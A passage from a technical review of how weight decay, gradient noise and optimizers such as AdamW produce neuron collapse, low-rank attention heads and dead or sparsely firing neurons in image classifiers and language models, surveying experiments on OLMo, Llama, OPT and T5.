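All of these runs used a weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. Momentum makes the effective learning rate about ten times the stated rate, so at a rate of 0.1 the decay timescale is about 2,000 steps. The 100,000-step run covers about 50 timescales, and the 1,000,000-step ResNet run at a rate of 0.02 covers about 100. A neuron that receives no useful gradient loses 90 per cent of its weight norm in 2.3 timescales, or about 4,600 steps at a rate of 0.1, so decay alone could remove many such neurons.

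The learning-rate experiments can't separate the effects of gradient noise and weight decay, because raising the rate increases the noise and also speeds up decay. The delayed drops can't separate them either, because the network had gone through about 5 decay timescales by 10,000 steps and about 20 by 40,000.

Varying the batch size is a better test, because it changes the noise but not the amount of decay per step. The theory predicts that smaller batches cause more collapse. But at a fixed learning rate of 0.02, the number of independent neurons changed irregularly with batch size. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because training draws examples without replacement and randomly alters the images. The results also fit the explanation that decay causes most of the collapse. The comparison is imperfect, because larger batches go through the data more often in the same number of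 steps.

Their label-noise experiments are better evidence that noise plays a role. With the learning rate and weight decay fixed, networks had fewer independent neurons when more labels were randomly made wrong. But wrong labels also weaken the signal, which makes it easier for weight decay to remove a neuron. If 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, the average difference between the correct class and the others falls by about 22 per cent.

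Ziyin trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128. With a weight decay of 0.001, the penultimate layer had blocks of highly correlated neurons. Such blocks were rare without decay, so high learning rates and small batches were not enough by themselves to make them common.

However, D'Angelo and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs suggest that removing decay can also reduce gradient noise. Ziyin's comparison shows that decay matters, but not whether it collapses neurons directly or by sustaining the noise. The comparison also measured the neurons' activity rather than their weights, and neurons with different weights can respond in similar ways.

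Experiments on small models show that noise alone can cause collapse. In a linear regression with 200 inputs and a batch size of one, Ziyin again wrote each weight as a product of two weights. Without weight decay or momentum, SGD found sparse solutions at high learning rates, while ordinary linear regression did not at any learning rate. In a matrix factorisation with 200 dimensions, strong noise lowered the rank of the solution, but not after Ziyin added skip connections that removed the symmetry. For the large classifiers, the evidence points at least as much to weight decay as to noise.

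### When similar neurons cannot separate again

Even neurons that are only nearly identical may stay together for a very long time. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network of two ReLU neurons that first learns a task that needs only one direction. Weight decay turns the neurons toward each other. A second task then rewards neurons that point in opposite directions.

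Under gradient flow, the neurons separate quickly. With a decay of 0.05, separation takes about 8.5 per cent of the time spent on the first task, plus a constant. SGD with small batches can fail to separate them for a time that grows exponentially as the learning rate shrinks.

The difference comes from the inputs that activate only one of the two neurons. If the angle between the neurons is δ, the share of such inputs is δ/π, and they provide all of the outward push. On every other input, both neurons receive the same linear update, and weight decay draws them closer together. Until SGD happens to sample one of the rare inputs, the angle keeps shrinking, which makes them rarer still. The expected number of such inputs in all future batches is about

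Bδ / (πλη).

With batches of 16, a learning rate of 0.001 and an angle of 0.000001 radians, this is about 0.1, so the neurons will probably never separate. With batches of 1,600, it is about 10. One simulation used batches of 16 and the same learning rate. After 400,000 steps on the first task, four SGD runs sampled none of these inputs and made no progress on the second task. Full-data gradient descent from the same weights did separate the neurons.

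In this model, weight decay brings the neurons together, and random sampling determines whether they can separate. The angle between them shrinks exponentially with decay, but only in inverse proportion to training time without it. Zhao and colleagues also show that SGD recovers after a fixed amount of training on the first task if the learning rate is small enough. The neurons become trapped only after long training with decay, since reducing the angle from 1 radian to 0.000001 takes about 14 decay timescales.

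### Collapse under Adam

The argument from shrinking steps has to change for Adam and AdamW. Ziyin writes that Adam-type optimizers also converge to symmetric saddle points, and supports this mainly with two earlier theoretical papers, one of them *Type-II Saddles*. In one small experiment, Ziyin trained a regression model with paired weights on ten tasks in turn, using Adam without momentum. The number of weights with no gradient rose from task to task, but it stayed low in ordinary regression and when Ziyin added weak noise to the gradients.

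If a neuron's weights are exactly zero and Adam's running averages for them are also zero, they stay there. But near zero, Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradients as SGD's do, so random steps keep the weights near the noise floor instead of pulling them to zero.

The exception is where gradients become smaller than ε, the constant that Adam adds to the divisor. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) shows in a simplified model without noise that Adam uses only the sign of gradients far above ε, but acts on gradients far below it like gradient descent with the learning rate divided by ε. For Llama 2 7B, with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and ε = 0.00001, that rate would be 30. Noise can again cause collapse in that range, but only if the curvature is small enough that such large steps don't push the weights outward.

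The case of identical neurons is different, because gradients do not vanish as two neurons approach each other. Nearly identical neurons receive almost the same gradients, so if their gradient histories are also similar, Adam divides both gradients by almost the same numbers. The difference between the gradients shrinks with the distance between the neurons, and it still does after this division. Adam can therefore preserve the multiplicative noise that stochastic collapse needs.

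Ramachandran and Sra turn this into a trapping condition for Adam and AdamW and measure it in a small transformer whose feed-forward layer had 512 neurons. The model learned modular arithmetic from 202 training examples, using AdamW for about 60,000 steps. For two chosen pairs of neurons, the condition held at 50 to 62 per cent of the checkpoints, and the overall drift pointed inward at 63 to 74 per cent.

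Weight decay pulled the neurons together. Without it, the average gradient pushed them apart at 89 to 95 per cent of checkpoints. The noise between the neurons shrank as they approached each other, which the argument depends on, but it contributed hundreds of times less than the drift did. Each batch contained 128 of the 202 examples, so there was little noise to begin with. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, raised the noise between neurons by a factor of 31 to 46, but the noise was still too weak to matter.

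The neurons moved together only intermittently, because the loss spiked 44 times during the run and each spike restarted the process. When a pair did approach between spikes, its squared distance typically took 800 to 1,400 steps to shrink by a factor of 2.7, compared with 333 steps for weight decay alone. Among neurons that still had substantial weights at the end, merging had reduced the number of distinct ones by 17 to 24 per cent. Most other close pairs were neurons that weight decay had driven toward zero together.

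This is partial collapse under conditions that strongly favour decay. The run covered about 90 decay timescales, compared with 8.2 for Llama 2 7B, and repeated a tiny dataset thousands of times. There appears to be no published test of stochastic collapse on a network trained on ImageNet or on a large language model, and Ramachandran and Sra leave such measurements to future work. Dead neurons have been counted in language models, but we can't tell from the counts whether noise was the cause. A direct test would vary the batch size while keeping the learning rate, weight decay and number of steps fixed, and compare the weights of the neurons that remain.

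## How much weight decay lowers the rank of attention

Researchers have measured collapse in large language models much more often for attention heads than for neurons. A head's weights act through two matrix products, the query-key product and the value-output product, but weight decay shrinks each factor separately. In theory, this makes decay act as a penalty that removes whole directions from each product and so lowers its rank. Experiments confirm that strong decay lowers the rank, but results conflict at λ = 0.1, the setting most developers use.

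### Decay on two factors

Write a product as W = ABᵀ, where A could be a head's output matrix and Bᵀ its value matrix. The nuclear norm of W, written ‖W‖∗, is the sum of its singular values. A penalty on this sum tends to set the smallest singular values to zero, just as a penalty on absolute values does for single weights. For any two factors,

‖W‖∗ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²),

and the two sides are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB, which means that the factors are balanced. In the two-weight model, this says that |uw| is at most ½(u² + w²), with equality when |u| = |w|. For balanced factors, the decay penalty (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is therefore exactly λ‖W‖∗.

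Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that the factors are balanced at every stationary point of the penalised loss. Let G be the negative gradient of the data loss with respect to W. At a stationary point, the gradient and decay cancel, so λA = GB and λB = GᵀA. Then λAᵀA and λBᵀB both equal AᵀGB, so AᵀA = BᵀB. Kobayashi et al. also prove that the penalised loss has the same local minima as a loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on W, when W is restricted to the ranks that the factors allow.

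Language models stop training long before they converge, but the two penalties can become nearly identical without convergence. Under gradient flow, this happens soon if the weights stay bounded, because weight decay shrinks AᵀA − BᵀB exponentially whatever the data.

A step of decay multiplies every singular value of the product by the same factor, (1 − ηλ)², so the drop in rank depends on how the gradient changes as the singular values shrink. In a single matrix, the gradient on a small singular value does not weaken as the value shrinks, so it can keep the value above zero. In a product, the gradient on each factor contains the other factor, so it weakens as both shrink. Growth and decay are then both proportional to size, and a direction vanishes if it grows more slowly than it decays.

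Suppose a linear model has uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, its loss is half the squared error, and the matrix that best fits the data has singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With λ = 0.4, weight decay divides each singular value by 1.4 if the model learns a single matrix. If the model learns a product of two matrices, weight decay instead subtracts 0.4 from each singular value and sets those below 0.4 to zero.

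| Singular value in the data | Single matrix | Product of two matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.6 |

The single matrix keeps a pseudo-rank of 1 because all five of its values are required to reach 95 per cent of their sum. For the product, three of the five are enough, so its pseudo-rank is 0.6. Kobayashi and colleagues obtained this pattern by gradient descent on two 5-by-5 matrices.

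### Does the argument hold for AdamW?

AdamW applies decay outside its normalised gradient step, so it does not minimise a penalised loss. Kobayashi and colleagues work out where it would come to rest without gradient noise. Each weight θ with gradient g then satisfies

λθ = −g/(|g| + ε).

The right-hand side is always smaller than 1 in size, so every weight stays below 1/λ in size, which is 10 at the default setting. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) uses an earlier theorem to argue that if AdamW converges, it solves a problem that limits each weight separately, which only loosely controls a product of matrices.

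For weights far below the limit, the equation is the same as for an ordinary penalty of strength ελ. Kobayashi and colleagues found that AdamW reached the solution this predicts in a toy problem with two numbers, each the product of two weights. But with λ = 0.1 and the ε of 10⁻⁸ that they used for language models, the penalty has a strength of one billionth and would remove almost nothing.

Gradient noise can make the penalty much stronger. Suppose the noise gives all entries of A and B about the same typical gradient size s. AdamW then divides every gradient by about s, so it acts roughly like SGD with a learning rate of η/s and a penalty of strength λs. In the two-weight model, s shrinks toward zero along with the weights, so decay cannot bring them all the way to zero. But each entry of a matrix contributes to many directions, so s stays about the same when one direction vanishes. A direction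 should then vanish if the slope of the loss along it is below λs.

This is approximate because AdamW's divisors differ from entry to entry. It predicts that rank falls as λ rises, and that the same λ has less effect with larger batches because averaging over more examples makes s smaller.

### First measurements in transformers

Kobayashi and colleagues first trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks on a memory task. The model was given 20 pairs of tokens, followed by a token from one of the pairs, and had to predict that token's partner. They varied weight decay only in the attention layers and kept it at 0.1 elsewhere. Stronger decay lowered the rank of the product of the value and output matrices. When decay in the attention layers was above zero, the imbalance between the two matrices approached zero, and it did so faster with stronger decay. Weight decay can therefore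 balance the matrices under AdamW, at least in a small model.

They then trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text dataset, using settings from the GPT-3 paper. The pseudo-rank of both products fell as attention decay rose, and λ = 0.1 already gave a noticeably lower rank than no decay. In a vision transformer trained for 24 hours on ImageNet, the pseudo-rank averaged over all heads and layers followed the same pattern. Only attention decay changed between runs, so these experiments show that it lowered the rank.

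The effect on prediction was small. The table gives perplexity on new text, where lower is better, with standard errors of 0.05 or less.

| Feed-forward λ | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.01 | 11.94 | 11.89 | 11.97 |
| 0.025 | 11.89 | 11.80 | 11.92 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

In every row, an attention decay of 0.1 gave the lowest perplexity, by 0.05 to 0.11 compared with none. Raising it to 0.25 lost most or all of that gain, so those models did about as well as the ones without attention decay. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that low rank in attention can damage language models, but the damage here is at most 0.12 points. Raising feed-forward decay from 0 to 0.25 had a larger effect, lowering perplexity by about 0.4.

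They recommend setting the two separately. The best combination in the table reaches 11.52, compared with 11.58 for the best run with a single value.

### Nearly equal norms in Llama 2

Kobayashi and colleagues examined the trained weights of Llama 2 7B to find out whether the penalty also acts in large models. In the first head of each layer, most matching rows of the query and key matrices had nearly equal squared norms, as did most matching rows of the value and output matrices. For all heads, the nuclear norm of the product of the paired matrices A and B almost equalled ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), as expected for balanced factors. A pretrained vision transformer gave similar results.

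A model that has not been trained at all would pass the same test. Suppose a head's query and key matrices start with independent random entries of the same typical size, which is common. Each has 128 rows of 4,096 entries, so the squared norms of matching rows differ by only about 3 per cent. The rows within each matrix are also nearly perpendicular to one another, so QQᵀ and KKᵀ are both close to the same multiple of the identity matrix. For k rows of n entries, the nuclear norm then falls short of its upper limit by a fraction of roughly

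k/(4n) = 128/(4 × 4,096) ≈ 0.8 per cent.

Such a head is also far from low-rank. Its pseudo-rank is about 0.94, close to the 0.95 of a matrix with 128 equal singular values.

Factors can also have equal norms without being balanced during training. They can start balanced and stay that way. Under AdamW, gradient noise and weight decay also bring matrices of the same shape to similar equilibrium norms, even without a symmetry. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) calculates this equilibrium for a query matrix and gives a time constant of about 4,167 steps at a learning rate of 0.0024 and λ = 0.1.

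Rotary position encoding is another reason for doubt. With it, weight decay in Llama 2 can balance only whole rotary planes, not single rows, so the match between rows must have another cause, such as equal initialisation or noise.

A better experiment would start the query matrix at twice the norm of the key matrix and train at several decay settings, including zero. If decay balances the two, the imbalance should shrink faster at higher λ and persist without decay. The experiment should also compare the off-diagonal entries of VVᵀ and OᵀO. Balancing makes these entries equal too, but if the two matrices reached the same norm separately, the entries need not match once training has made the singular values uneven.

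Some existing models already start with unequal norms in the value and output matrices. In Kobayashi and colleagues' language models, the output matrices' initial entries were about 0.14 times as large as the value matrices', so their squared norms were about 2 per cent as large. The published results for these models include rank and perplexity but not norms. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the output matrices started at zero. Under AdamW, their rank rose until the end of training, so the effects of an unequal start can last a whole run.

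This is consistent with the argument about rank, because if the factors are balanced from the start, weight decay also acts as a nuclear-norm penalty from the start. But equal norms don't show that the penalty was strong enough to lower the rank.

### Near-full rank at the default setting

Han and colleagues repeated the rank measurements in more modern models, using the same definition of pseudo-rank. In OLMo-2-1B, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the rank of both products fell steadily as λ rose from 0 to 1, but at the default of 0.1 both were still nearly full-rank. Both were also nearly full-rank in the fully trained OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on about 144 times as much data.

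At λ = 1.0, the query-key product had about half its full rank, while the value-output product was still close to full rank. The contrast was sharper in the Llama-style models, where the value-output rank hardly changed up to λ = 1.0 and then collapsed at higher λ, along with the models' performance.

Stronger decay often gave these models better results after fine-tuning, even though it lowered the rank. The table compares the decay that gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning with the decay that gave the best results on six sets of reasoning problems afterwards.

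| Model | Tokens per parameter | λ with lowest loss | λ with best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-style 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-style 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The 4B row compares only three values of λ (0, 0.1 and 1.0). In the longer OLMo run, λ = 1.0 raised the loss by about 0.1 and lowered accuracy on general benchmarks from 0.61 to 0.56, but after fine-tuning this model did better than the default one.

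This result may still be consistent with Kobayashi and colleagues' warning about low-rank attention, because Han and colleagues also raised decay in the feed-forward layers, which accounted for most of the benefit in the 125-million-parameter models. Stronger decay could therefore improve a model through its feed-forward layers even if the lower rank of attention contributes nothing or does slight harm. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that the theory linking decay to low rank does not establish a link between low rank and performance on new data. An experiment that changed only attention decay before fine-tuning would help settle the question.

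### Run length

Differences in run length explain part of the disagreement. If a direction receives no gradient, weight decay shrinks it in both factors, so after T decay timescales its size in the product is e^(−2T) of the original. The table applies this to the models in both studies. The 125-million-parameter runs had about 103,000 steps, a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a cosine schedule, which gives 5.7 timescales at λ = 0.1.

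| Run | λ | Timescales | Left of a direction without gradient | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, the Pile | 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.001% | Noticeably lower than without decay |
| OLMo-2-1B, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.1 | 0.31 | 54% | Nearly full |
| OLMo-2-1B, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.2% | Query-key about half, value-output nearly full |
| OLMo-2-1B, 140 tokens per parameter | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.07% | Generally lower than in the other two OLMo runs at λ = 0.1 |
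| OLMo-2-1B, fully trained | 0.1 | about 42 | none | Nearly full |

In the short OLMo run at the default setting, weight decay would shrink each direction by less than half, which is too little to remove even a useless one. The near-full rank in this run is therefore not evidence against the nuclear-norm argument. At λ = 1.0, the run covers about half as many timescales as Kobayashi and colleagues' run at λ = 0.1, and the query-key rank does fall.

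The fully trained model is harder to explain. Weight decay acted for dozens of its timescales, yet nearly every direction is still in use, so something must have counteracted the decay.

Han and colleagues suggest that the run with 140 tokens per parameter had a lower rank than both the shorter and the longer run because of its learning-rate schedule. Its learning rate was nearly constant and then fell to zero, whereas the other two runs used a cosine schedule. The final drop covers only 0.2 timescales, so weight decay can't have had much time to act during it. If the schedule is responsible, the long constant phase probably matters more.

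Run length alone may also explain this pattern. A model starts with near-full rank because its initial weights are random. Over the first few timescales, decay erases the random part, while only the strongest patterns in the data have had time to grow, so the rank falls. Weaker patterns catch up later. If the gradient along a direction is 1.5 times the level required to offset decay, the direction grows at first by a factor of about 2.7 per timescale. At that rate it would grow about 37-fold in 3.6 timescales, while 42 timescales would be far more than enough for it to reach its final size. The rank would therefore fall and then rise again. Measuring the rank at regular intervals during one long run would test this and separate the effect of run length from that of the schedule.

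### Signal and batch size

Weight decay removes a direction only if the gradient along it is too weak to counter it, so the same decay strength λ can remove many directions in one model and none in another. For AdamW, whether the gradient is too weak depends on how it compares with λ·s, where s is the typical size of a single entry's gradient. Averaging over B examples shrinks the noise in s by a factor of √B.

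Kobayashi and colleagues used about 97,000 tokens per batch, and Han and colleagues used about 22 times as many, 2.1 million, for OLMo-2-1B. If noise dominates the gradients and everything else is equal, this makes s 4.7 times smaller in the OLMo runs. Those runs would then need λ = 0.47 to match the penalty that λ = 0.1 gave in the smaller model.

This fits the measurements reasonably well, since the rank of OLMo's query-key product decreases in that range of λ. But the two studies differ in model size, training text and learning rate, all of which affect the gradients. A direct test would keep λ and the number of timescales fixed and change only the batch size.

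The results also suggest that the value-output product carries more signal per direction than the query-key product. In the Llama-style 1B model, λ = 1.0 gives 2.1 timescales, which is enough to shrink a direction that receives no gradient to about 1.5 per cent of its size. But the value-output rank stayed almost constant, so gradients must have sustained most of those directions.

### Architecture

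The nuclear-norm argument applies fully to Kobayashi and colleagues' language models. These models add position information to the input vectors and do not normalise queries or keys, so every change of basis that the proof relies on, in both products, leaves the models' outputs unchanged.

The argument does not apply in this simple form to either product in OLMo 2 because of the model's normalisation, so a high rank at the default setting is unsurprising. But this means the argument can't explain why λ = 1.0 halves the query-key rank. Strong decay must lower it in another way, perhaps by making the matrices rotate faster during training.

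In the Llama-style models, Han and colleagues found that weight decay lowers the rank of the query-key products before that of the value-output products. If symmetry determined how easily decay lowers rank, the order would be reversed, because the value-output products keep the full change-of-basis symmetry, while rotary encoding leaves the query-key products with only a small part of it. The strength of the gradients seems to matter more than the number of symmetries.

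Sharing keys and values may also make collapse harder. In the Llama-style models, eight query heads share each value matrix, so the penalty applies jointly to that matrix and all eight output matrices. It cannot remove a direction from the value matrix while any of the eight heads relies on it. Sharing does not explain the results for OLMo-2-1B, because every head in that model has its own keys and values.

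### What counts as full rank

Pseudo-rank is a fraction of the number of singular values, n, so it depends on how researchers count n. OLMo-2-1B has 2,048 channels and heads of size 128, so a head's query-key product is a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix with at most 128 nonzero singular values. If n were 2,048, its pseudo-rank could not exceed about 6 per cent. "Nearly full-rank" therefore only makes sense if n is the head size, 128.

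If the two studies used different values of n, their absolute results might not be comparable, but this could not hide an effect of decay. Changing n multiplies every result for a given architecture by the same number, so the ratio between runs with and without decay stays the same.

The choice of measure matters more. Another common measure is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. A head with one singular value of 10 and 127 of 1 has a stable rank of (100 + 127)/100 ≈ 2.3 out of 128, which looks like near-total collapse. But its pseudo-rank is 0.95, because it takes 122 of the 128 values to reach 95 per cent of their sum.

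Reports of low rank in language models can therefore be consistent with Han and colleagues' results. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) found stable ranks far below the matrix dimensions in several large language models. It also showed that stable rank falls as decay rises, but that result came from a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained with SGD. The large-model measurements don't show how much of the low stable rank comes from decay.

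### Single matrices and direct penalties

Other recent work measures individual weight matrices instead of products. Multiplying balanced factors squares their singular values, so moderately uneven singular values in the factors become much more uneven in the product. For example, 1 and 0.3 in each factor become 1 and 0.09 in the product.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, measured effective rank, which is based on how evenly the singular values are distributed. Yunis trained an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model at four decay settings each. Higher decay lowered the effective rank in all four networks, and too much decay drove the weights toward zero. The three networks trained with AdamW used settings of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, so the experiments show the direction of the effect but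 give little information about where between 0.1 and 1 it becomes strong.

Yunis also checked whether the main singular directions of consecutive matrices line up, as they would if the matrices were balanced factors of a linear network. The alignment was weak in most cases and clearer in the transformer with the highest decay. Query and key matrices, which have no activation function between them, were better aligned than most neighbouring pairs. Alignment is more informative than equal norms, because independent random matrices do not line up.

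Yunis suggests that language modelling may need a higher rank than image classification because a model has to memorise many rare words. Small experiments in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) suggest the opposite. AdamW collapsed the stable rank of a small language model trained on Shakespeare, but not that of a similar-sized vision transformer trained on small photographs. But Shakespeare's works contain far fewer rare patterns than the trillions of tokens used to train a large model.

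*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) replaces ordinary weight decay with a nuclear-norm penalty on each matrix, which subtracts about ηλ from every singular value at each step. A singular value of 0.1 therefore shrinks as much as it would under ordinary decay with a λ ten times larger. In a Llama-style model with 257 million parameters, the penalty with λ = 0.7 cut the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the loss by 1.1 per cent, compared with no penalty.

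A language model can therefore lose much of its rank with little harm to its performance, but ordinary weight decay does not remove that rank. Andriianov and colleagues also compressed models with 500 million parameters by replacing their matrices with low-rank ones, allowing the loss to rise by up to 4 per cent. They could make the models 1.89 times smaller after training with the direct penalty, but only 1.14 times smaller after training with ordinary weight decay.

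Applying the penalty only during a short fine-tuning stage, to a model already trained with ordinary decay, required a much larger λ to lower the rank noticeably and led to considerably higher loss at the same rank.

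## Inactive neurons and sparse activations in large models

Chen and colleagues found vanished neurons in image classifiers by measuring weights. In large language models, researchers have mostly recorded whether neurons fire, meaning whether their activation functions output a nonzero value. Few neurons fire on any one token, and some never fire. Firing is an unreliable sign of collapse, because a neuron can stop firing while its weights are still large or keep firing after they have shrunk to nearly zero.

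### Zero weights, dead neurons and rare firing

A feed-forward layer can have zero weights, sparse activations, and dead neurons, which never fire on a large sample of inputs. Theories of symmetry-driven collapse directly predict only zero weights.

A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and bias b fires on an input x when w·x + b is positive. Dividing w and b by 1,000 doesn't change the sign, so the neuron still fires on the same inputs and wouldn't be counted as dead, even though its output is a thousand times smaller. A neuron with large weights never fires if its bias is negative enough. Even without a bias, it can never fire if all inputs share a common direction and its weights point the opposite way.

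A downward shift in a neuron's pre-activation, w·x + b, can make the neuron fire rarely or, if the shift is larger, die. Suppose w·x + b follows a normal distribution across tokens. If the mean is 2 standard deviations below zero, the neuron fires on 2.3 per cent of tokens. If the mean is 5.5 standard deviations below zero, the neuron fires on about one token in 50 million and would appear dead in most samples.

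### Dead neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted dead neurons in OPT, a family of open language models with ReLU units and 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, legal texts, medical abstracts and online discussions, and counted a neuron as dead if it never fired.

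The dead neurons were in the first half of each network, and almost every neuron in the second half fired at some point. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of neurons were dead. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have more neurons than they need because they mostly handle a limited number of words and short phrases. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that each detect one small group of tokens, such as the spellings of "weather" with and without a capital. This could explain why a model can function with dead neurons in its early layers, but not what made those neurons inactive.

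A neuron may also appear dead because it responds to something too rare to appear in the sample. If tokens were independent and a neuron was inactive on 20 million of them, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that it fires less than once in about 6.7 million tokens. It could still fire up to 15,000 times over 100 billion training tokens.

### Counts in newer models

*Aurora* (2026) reports dead neurons in two more recent language models, Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2. Gradients were accumulated for 1,000 steps with the weights frozen, then compared with thresholds that had identified dead neurons in the paper's own experiments. A count based on gradients doesn't require exact zeros, but it can't easily distinguish an inactive neuron from one with tiny weights.

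Rnj-1 has 524,288 feed-forward neurons. Many of those in the early layers were dead, but after layer ten the share was consistently below 0.1 per cent. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28 per cent of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead. The pattern by depth resembles OPT's. More than 99 per cent of Rnj-1's dead neurons were dead on all four datasets tested, so few of them were inactive only because of the kind of text used.

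Most current language models use gated units with smooth functions such as SiLU, whose output is almost never exactly zero, so it is harder to define a dead neuron, one that never fires. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training gated models with ReLU in the gate. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer fired on each token. A mild penalty on the size of activations cut this to 29 and left more than 30 per cent of neurons dead, counted over training batches of about a million tokens. Developers don't normally use such a penalty, so the 30 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary gated models.

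These neurons died too early for weight decay to have shrunk their weights to near zero. The share of dead neurons settled after about 1,000 steps, including 600 steps of warmup to a learning rate of 0.001. At λ = 0.1, decay alone could have shrunk a weight by only about 7 per cent by then.

Cetin and colleagues could also revive the neurons. After each training step, if a neuron's gate was always negative, they shrank its gate weights by 10 per cent and added a little random noise. This almost entirely prevented dead neurons, and average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.6 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent without it.

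### Few neurons fire on each token

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) studied the language model T5 and the vision transformer ViT, both with ReLU. At the start of training, about half of the neurons fired on each token, as expected with random weights. By the end, 3.0 per cent fired in T5-Base and 6.3 per cent in ViT-B/16. Making T5 wider or deeper reduced the percentage further.

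Li and colleagues tested whether activations are sparse because real images and labels have a simple structure that a few neurons can capture. When they trained ViT with random labels, fewer than 10 per cent of neurons fired in each layer. The result was the same when they replaced the images with random pixels. They also trained the model on an endless supply of new random images with random labels, so that it could not memorise them. The share then rose to between 10 and 20 per cent in the middle layers, still far below the half that fired before training.

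Sparse activation is poor evidence that a network has found a simple solution, because few neurons fire on each input even when a model has to memorise random labels and there is no simple rule to learn.

Li and colleagues prove that the loss itself pushes activations down at the start of training. Suppose the last layer's output is the sum of each activation aⱼ times an outgoing weight vector vⱼ, the target is y, and the loss is half the squared error. The slope of the loss with respect to a positive activation aᵢ is

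aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ) − vᵢ·y.

If the outgoing weights are random, independent and zero on average, the last two terms average to zero. The remaining term is positive, so gradient descent lowers the activation. Before the network has learned anything, each active neuron mostly adds random error to the output, so reducing its activity reduces the error.

The ordinary gradient produces this push, even without gradient noise or weight decay. But the proof covers only the start of training, because the outgoing weights soon depend on the labels. It also shows that activations shrink, but not that they reach zero.

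Sparse activations may also make a model more robust to label noise. Li and colleagues trained a ViT that kept only the 128 largest activations in each feed-forward layer. Its ImageNet accuracy was 74.83 per cent, compared with 74.85 per cent for the ordinary model. When 80 per cent of the training labels were random, the restricted model reached 30.8 per cent and the ordinary one 25.4 per cent.

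### Silent on one token, active on another

Most neurons that are silent on one token fire on others. Li and colleagues recorded the activations of the 3,072 neurons in the first encoder layer of a pretrained T5-Base on 409,600 tokens. None was dead, although 93.5 per cent fired on fewer than a tenth of the tokens. The least active neuron fired on about 0.001 per cent, or roughly four tokens, so a sample of a few thousand tokens would probably have missed its activity. The other layers were similar.

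Activation sparsity depends more on the layer in the small models that Wild and Anderson (2024) followed through training in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*. Their main model had six layers with 32,768 neurons each. The table gives the percentage of neurons that fired on an average token and the percentage that fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

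| Layer | In a batch, start of training | In a batch, end of training | On a token, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 79.3 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 90.9 | 71.0 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 88.2 | 86.1 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 87.5 | 95.6 | 3.0 |

In the last layer, 97 per cent of neurons are inactive on a typical token, but more than nine tenths of those are active on other tokens in the batch. The first layer's activations are also very sparse, but about nine tenths of its inactive neurons stay inactive on every token in the batch, so most of the layer's neurons are dead.

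The last layer also gained active neurons. About 12 per cent of its neurons were silent in the first batch and active by the end, while only 4 per cent went from active to silent. A dead ReLU neuron in a deep layer can start firing again when earlier layers change its inputs, unless all its weights are zero.

At step 50,000, Wild and Anderson switched off every neuron that had not fired in the current batch, about 30 per cent of the total, and kept them off for the rest of the million-step run. Accuracy did not change measurably. Switching off the same share of neurons at random ruined performance.

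When Wild and Anderson trained a new model from scratch, with each layer cut to the number of neurons the earlier model had used, a similar fraction became inactive again. The first layer used 7,455 neurons in the earlier model but only 1,364 in the smaller one. The new model also performed substantially worse. A network may therefore benefit from extra neurons early in training even if many of them later become useless, and the number still active at the end doesn't show how many it needed.

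### Data, size and activation function

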